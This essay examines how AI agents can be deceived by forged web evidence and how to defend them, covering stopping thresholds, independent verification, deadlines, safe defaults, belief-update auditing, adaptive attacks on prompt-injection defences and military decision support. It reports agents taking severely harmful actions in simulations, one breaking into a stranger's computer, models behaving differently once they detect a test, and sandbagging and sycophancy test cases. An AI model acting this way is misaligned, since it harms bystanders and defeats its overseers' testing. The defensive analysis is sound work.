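An agent's threshold for stopping should depend on how much harm it could do, not how strange the situation looks. If it stopped at every oddity, it would never finish anything. Heuer makes a similar point about intelligence work, where giving more weight to alarming signs produces more false alarms, which cause problems of their own.

Suppose an agent comes across 100 oddities during a long task, and each time there is a 5% chance that the system is real. In 98 cases, its next step is minor, such as reading a public page, and would do harm of 1 on a real system. In the other two, it would do harm of 1,000. Stopping to ask still counts as a loss of 1 and always prevents the harm.

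| Policy | Cost of stopping | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 104.9 | 104.9 |
| Stop at every oddity | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stop when *pH* > *c* | 2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |

In this example, the objection applies to the agent that always stops, which does hardly better than the one that never stops. The third agent asks only twice. It needs to know which of its steps could cause serious harm, but that is often easier to judge than whether an entire environment is real. Publishing malicious code to a public registry, for instance, is dangerous on any real network.

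Developers do take this objection seriously. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The second version's training left out those tasks and also penalised unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake, and no longer thinks they did much to make the model lazy. Because the two versions differed in more than one way, the comparison does not show how much the penalty on questions improved usability.

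Newer models seem more careful. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation. They were right, so it is hard to predict from these tests what they would do on a real network.

An agent also needs a way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's computer. When Anthropic reran the research model with clear permission to end an impossible task, it always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone.

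## Using agents where someone wants to deceive them

Letting an agent give up on a question is safe only if nobody gains when it does. The heater's seller gains if the shopping agent gives up on the tip-over question and leaves out its warning. Developers usually want an unsure agent to gather more evidence or ask a person. This is sensible when the doubt comes from an accident or an honest disagreement, but when someone is trying to deceive the agent, whether it is sensible depends on the kind of deception.

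An agent can counter misleading deception with a check that the deceiver does not control. With ambiguity-increasing deception, more checking may only use up time, which helps a deceiver who wants to delay the agent. The agent therefore needs a deadline and a safe action to take when the deadline passes.

### Checking through another channel

Further reports from a channel that one deceiver controls add little, as the five spies with a single controller showed, and they can do harm. Heuer cites experiments in which extra information generally made people more confident in their judgements but no more accurate, because they fitted it into the view they already held. An agent that opens ten more review sites controlled by the deceiver may become surer that the heater is safe without learning anything about it.

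The other channel has to be one the deceiver can't write to. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, includes a maxim named after R. V. Jones that deception becomes harder as the target gains channels, but more believable as the deceiver gains control of them. NATO doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, tells planners to make sure the enemy can confirm the false story with its own sensors in the time available. Similarly, the heater's seller could expect an agent to search for the test certificate, and so publish a page that appears to confirm it. A better check is to consult the laboratory's own register, at an address the developer stored beforehand.

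The usual rule of checking when unsure won't prompt a check if the agent has been misled into confidence. Whether to check should therefore depend on how much harm the action could do, as with the threshold for stopping. For example, the instruction "Confirm the certificate before buying any heater" applies however confident the agent is.

### Deadlines and safe defaults

An agent in doubt may gain from one more search, but it needs a way to decide when to stop. Suppose that settling the question is worth £10 more to the buyer than the safe default, and that each search costs £1. Another search is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10% chance of settling the question. An agent that starts with no idea of this chance can use Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* searches have all failed, the rule estimates the chance that the next will succeed as

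1/(*n* + 2)

The estimated chance that another search will succeed is 33% after one failure and 10% after eight, so the agent should stop after eight. If an opponent plants a new contradiction before every search, the real chance is zero, but the agent loses only £8. Without a stopping rule, the opponent could keep it searching indefinitely.

In war, the deadline for a decision depends on how long it takes to act. Under US doctrine, according to Ryan and Singer, deception planners should allow for the time the enemy needs to collect and analyse intelligence, decide and act. If an attack could come on Friday and the defender's reserve needs two days to move, the defender must decide by Wednesday, so the attacker only needs to keep the defender in doubt until Thursday.

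A deadline can itself make an agent easier to deceive. A forger who knows the deadline can release the best forgery just before it, when the agent has no time to check. Sellers also invent deadlines, for example with a countdown clock or a notice that only two heaters remain. The agent's owner should therefore set the deadline before the agent reads anything, and the agent should not change an important decision because of late evidence it cannot check.

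The safe default is harder to justify, because which choice is safe depends on who is deceiving the agent. An agent that rejects every heater whose safety is disputed stops a seller from getting a dangerous one chosen, but a rival could get a good heater rejected by inventing a dispute. The buyer loses little in either case, since there are other heaters.

Some decisions have no safe default. Ryan and Singer report that Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overwhelm Ukraine's air defences and confuse the people directing them. Suppose 100 drones arrive, 60 of them decoys, and the defenders have 50 interceptors. If they can't tell the drones apart, they will hit about 20 of the 40 real ones. If they wait until they can, all 40 may get through. A deadline still helps, but the defenders have to choose the action with the smallest expected loss.

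### Whether a human reviewer helps

People fall for forged evidence too, so asking a person to check may add little protection. A reviewer who reads the same pages as the agent can be deceived by the same forgeries. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each accept 40% of forgeries. If their mistakes are unrelated, 16% of forgeries will get past both, but if the same forgeries fool both, 40% will. The true figure is probably in between, because a forger who removes every contradiction makes the text more convincing to any reader.

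Organisations add to the problem. Heuer points out that decision-makers want an interpretation within two or three days of an event, often before there is enough evidence for one. Once analysts have put a view in writing, they and their organisation have an interest in defending it. People may also avoid considering deception because it casts doubt on what little evidence they have.

This objection is strong against a reviewer who only reads the agent's report, but much weaker against one who has information the agent lacks. A person can, for example, call the laboratory or tip the heater over. Reviewers should also see the evidence before they read the agent's argument, as the monitoring of Mythos 5 suggested.

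Asking also takes time, and the deceiver may want that delay. An agent that sends a question should say when it needs the answer and what it will do if none arrives.

### Defences and what they cost

**Records of origin** let an agent count its sources correctly. The agent keeps each claim with its page, publisher and date, and treats five sites with one owner as one source. This takes extra lookups, and the owner is sometimes impossible to identify. A digital signature can show that a laboratory published a report and that nobody altered it, but not that the laboratory tested the heater properly. Raghavan and Schneier (2025) similarly argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that checksums, signatures and audit logs can't verify how a model interprets what it reads. Agents must also use the independent sources they have, which the ten search agents that Bi and colleagues tested rarely did.

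An agent can list several hypotheses, including deception, and test them. Heuer recommends listing hypotheses because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and nobody can choose an explanation they haven't considered. For example, the agent might write down what it would expect to find if the seller owned the review site, then look for it. This requires little more than extra text. The best evidence that it helps is indirect. Attacking agents recognised decoy computers far more often when they knew which signs to look for. Deceptive Intent Shielding, which warns a model about the motive behind evidence, still needs to be tested on honest evidence.

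Abstaining keeps the agent from endorsing a falsehood, but it can give a deceiver what they want, as it did with the blocker documents. Abstaining is more useful when the agent also says what would settle the question. If a buyer asks about a heater, answering "the evidence is mixed" helps the seller, but a buyer who reads "I could not find this heater in the laboratory's register" knows what to do next.

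**Reversible actions** limit the damage even when nobody has noticed the deception. The agent could order from a shop that accepts returns and ask the buyer not to use the heater until the certificate arrives. The return period has to be long enough to discover the problem, and the shop may charge more. The request not to use the heater matters more than the refund, because a refund can't undo a fire. None of the experiments discussed here measures how much harm this approach prevents.

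Filtering text and marking it as untrusted reduced successful false claims in POTEMKIN, but the agents then completed far fewer honest tasks. Zhan and colleagues regained ten percentage points of honest task completion by making the filter less strict, but no setting they tried kept completion above 70% while holding successful attacks below 20%. Raghavan and Schneier doubt that marking can stop prompt injection, because attackers can copy the markers or claim a higher authority.

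**A second agent that argues for deception** acts as a devil's advocate. Heuer recommends devil's advocates and competing analyses, and suggests a permanent counterdeception staff for questions too large for one analyst. But Heuer warns that this staff should not become an institutionalised devil's advocate, partly because colleagues would learn to ignore people who always reach the same conclusion. A second agent has the same problem, because it can explain almost any evidence as deception, so it should have to name a fact that the first agent can check. It also costs more to run, gives attackers another model to target, and adds little if it reads only the same evidence as the first agent.

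### Recording why a belief changed

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a system that combines several of these defences. The agent's software stores each belief with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source, and a score for how easily someone could manipulate it. When the agent reads a new page, a language model proposes a change to the stored belief. The software then checks the evidence and its origin, and accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it. It logs the decision so that a developer can later see which page changed which belief.

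One example is an online sale in which the seller uses multiple accounts to bid and comment so that demand looks strong. A buyer's agent may conclude from the accounts' agreement that the item is valuable, although nobody has provided evidence about the item itself. The proposed system traces the messages to their origins and treats accounts that share an origin as dependent on the same evidence.

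The software also limits how far one piece of evidence can move a belief:

largest change = *η* × *Q* × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*)

Here *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, and *r* measures signs of pressure such as urgency or repetition. All three run from 0 to 1, and *η* scales the change in belief. If *η* is 1 and *u* is 0.5, a pushy review with *Q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.4 can change the belief by at most 0.09, compared with at most 0.45 for a laboratory report with *Q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.

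The uncertainty term looks like a mistake for an agent that someone is trying to confuse. Good evidence should usually move a doubtful belief more than a settled one, but this formula allows less change as doubt increases. If contradictory reviews have raised *u* to 0.9, the laboratory's report can move the belief by only 0.09. A deceiver could also delay the agent by supplying conflicting records of origin. Missing or conflicting records can be enough to make the software hold an important change for verification, and it then suspends any action that depends on that change. The verification step therefore needs a deadline too.

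Li and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-4o mini misleading material over four rounds. On its own, the agent accepted 74 of 240 unsafe changes. A list of verified origins reduced this to 24. The full system reduced it to none, without blocking any of the 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the checks for shared origins and for the build-up of small changes, the number returned to 74. This is good evidence that those checks prevented the unsafe changes, but the test used only the kinds of attack they were built to catch. In a simpler test with 400 attacks on the agent's choice of tools, a list of trusted tools and the full system each stopped every attack.

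Another test used 1,013 deceptive cases involving images and, in the runs shown here with a defence, up to 1,013 honest ones:

| Defence | Unsafe answers that got through | Honest cases wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 0% |
| A language model judging alone | 3.7% | 25.1% |
| Full system, original setting | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| Full system, strictest setting | 1.8% | 18.7% |

When the model judged alone, it missed few unsafe answers but blocked a quarter of the honest cases. Similar false suspicion is to be expected from a second agent that looks for deception. The full system balances the two errors better, but a strict setting still blocks many honest cases. The test cases include sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, and sycophancy, where it tells users what they want to hear. The test therefore partly measures whether a model deceives others, which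 makes the figures a weaker guide than they seem to whether forged evidence can deceive it.

### Forgers who adapt

None of the figures for these defences comes from a test in which the forger knew the defence and could revise the forgery to get past it. Zhan and colleagues used fixed attacks, and Li and colleagues left adaptive settings and forged records of origin to later work. Some deceivers in earlier experiments adapted, such as the adviser that timed its lies to a team's trust, but they faced no defence of this kind. Researchers have run such tests on defences against prompt injection, and Qiusi Zhan, Richard Fang and colleagues found that adaptive attacks broke the defences they tested (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, 2025).

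Repeated attempts improve a forger's chance of success even if the forger learns nothing from them. If a defence lets through 5% of forgeries, a forger who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Li and colleagues found no failures in 240 cases, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6%. At that rate, a forger who made 100 independent attempts would have an 80% chance of at least one success.

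Defences that don't depend on recognising a forgery should hold up better against a forger who knows about them. A forger who knows that the agent checks the laboratory's register still has to alter the register, and one who knows about a spending cap is still limited by it. But the forger can try to trigger whatever the agent does by default, so the owner should assume that opponents know the default.

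### Buying and research on the open web

Raghavan and Schneier describe agents using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots. For Boyd, getting "inside" an opponent's loop meant acting faster than they did. An adversary who controls what a web agent reads is inside its loop more literally, because the adversary supplies the observations. Acting faster then doesn't help the agent, and leaves it less time to check. Pilots also had some protection because an enemy had to do something physical to jam or evade radar, whereas anyone can write that a heater passed a test.

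They conclude, by argument rather than experiment, that an agent can have only two of three properties: fast, smart and secure. This is too pessimistic if it means that a secure agent must do everything slowly. A shopping agent can compare prices and colours quickly and check only the few claims that could hurt someone.

For the heater, ordinary code could check that the certificate is in the laboratory's register before it allows payment. If the certificate isn't there, or the register hasn't responded by the evening, the agent chooses another heater with a confirmed certificate and tells the buyer why. The agent never has to work out which review site is fake. This check would exclude good heaters from makers that cannot afford certification, and it would fail if the seller could alter the register. It would still be a strong defence against forged reviews, which are much easier to produce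 than a false register entry.

Research is harder to protect because there is often no register to consult, and a false claim in one report can spread to others. When an agent can't verify a claim, the closest thing to a safe default is to include it, name its source and say that it has no independent support. Readers would soon ignore such a note if it followed every sentence, so the agent should use it only for claims that its conclusion depends on. A research agent also needs a limit on how many references it follows, because fake papers that cite each other can always supply another.

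### Military decision support

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI may help those who hide more than those who search, although some military planners have expected better sensors and AI to end surprise in war. Those who hide can study their own forces in detail to plan a deception, while those who search have only incomplete and possibly false data. Geist and Blumenthal imagine "fog of war machines", programs that plan deceptions automatically. One example they give is a computer-generated picture that looks like a room but contains no recognisable object. An army might create the same effect on the enemy's sensors with decoys and false radio traffic, leaving both people and programs unable to interpret what they detect. A detector trained to spot fakes might not help against this ambiguity-increasing deception if the enemy had few genuine signals for comparison.

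Geist developed the argument in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, gives two reasons why commanders would still lack a complete view if they had more data. First, a commander needs a theory of which data to trust, and any data used to build that theory might also be false. Second, many different situations can fit the same sensor readings, and the computation needed to find the right one can grow faster than the computing power available.

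Lin points out that the computing problem applies to the worst cases, that ordinary ones may be manageable, and that an approximate answer is often good enough. But a deceiver has some control over which case the system faces, and would look for one it handles badly. Geist's stronger reason is the one about data, because better algorithms could weaken the argument about computing but wouldn't show the commander which data to trust.

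The war in Ukraine supports the claim that deception still works despite better sensors, but it does not yet support the prediction about machines that plan deception. In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played recorded voices. Earlier that year, Ukraine gathered troops in its Sumy region and used them to invade Russia's Kursk region. The troops were visible, but their supposed purpose, defending Sumy, was plausible. Ryan and Singer conclude that surprise would have been impossible if the battlefield were transparent. They expect deceivers to target the algorithms that advise commanders as well as the commanders. The RAND Corporation report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) advises the US military to look for ways of using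 AI that exploit deception. Geist is one of its seven authors, so the report is not independent support.

An AI system watching Sumy would have been more useful if it had presented both explanations, defence and invasion, than if it had reported "defence, 80% likely". It could also have listed the equipment that only an invasion would need, and given the latest time a reserve could leave and still reach Kursk in time. The commander could then have sent a drone to look for that equipment, and moved part of the reserve if the drone had found nothing conclusive by that time. Moving part of the reserve weakens other positions, which may be what a deceiver wants, but it does less harm than committing everything to one explanation.

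Holding fire is often the safest default when a system proposes a target, because a mistaken strike is irreversible. But the decoy drones show that holding fire can also lead to deaths. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) raises the question of who is legally responsible if an AI-made deception leads an enemy to strike civilians by mistake.

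Commanders can act on false beliefs even when no one has deceived them, as in the US strike of 28 February 2026 that hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 120 children. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials blamed outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI, among other failures. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) also reports that warnings were ignored, and says that the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir, whose Maven system helped select targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

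### What to measure before using an agent

A test for an agent that will face deceivers should include honest, misleading and confusing versions of the same task, and record at least five things:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Wrong certainty | Runs in which the agent confidently states or acts on something false, as a share of all runs, including those where it abstains |
| Delay | Extra time and tool calls compared with the honest version, and how often the agent misses its deadline |
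| Abstention | How often the agent declines to answer, with separate figures for cases where the evidence was sufficient and where it was not |
| False suspicion | How often the agent rejects genuine evidence as fake, including genuine evidence that looks odd |
| Recovery | Whether an agent that has accepted a falsehood corrects its answer, notes and plans after it reads independent evidence |

An agent can do well on any one of these measures for a bad reason. If it distrusts everything, its wrong certainty will be zero, but its false suspicion will be 100%. If it answers at once, it will have no delay, however often it is wrong. The tester should also weight the results by harm, since buying a dangerous heater is much worse than taking another ten minutes to choose one.

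The forger in the test should know the agent's defences, its deadline and what it does by default, and be able to revise the deception after each failure. Testers could then report how the results change with the number of attempts. An agent that resists the first forgery but accepts the tenth is a poor choice for a website where sellers can keep trying to deceive it.

These figures should cover only runs in which the agent used its tools, and the share of such runs should be reported with them. Suppose an agent uses its tools in 40 of 100 runs and ends up confidently wrong in 20 of those 40, but in none of the other 60. It is confidently wrong in 20% of all runs, but in 50% of the runs where it used its tools. An owner who needs the agent to search the web should plan for the 50% rate.
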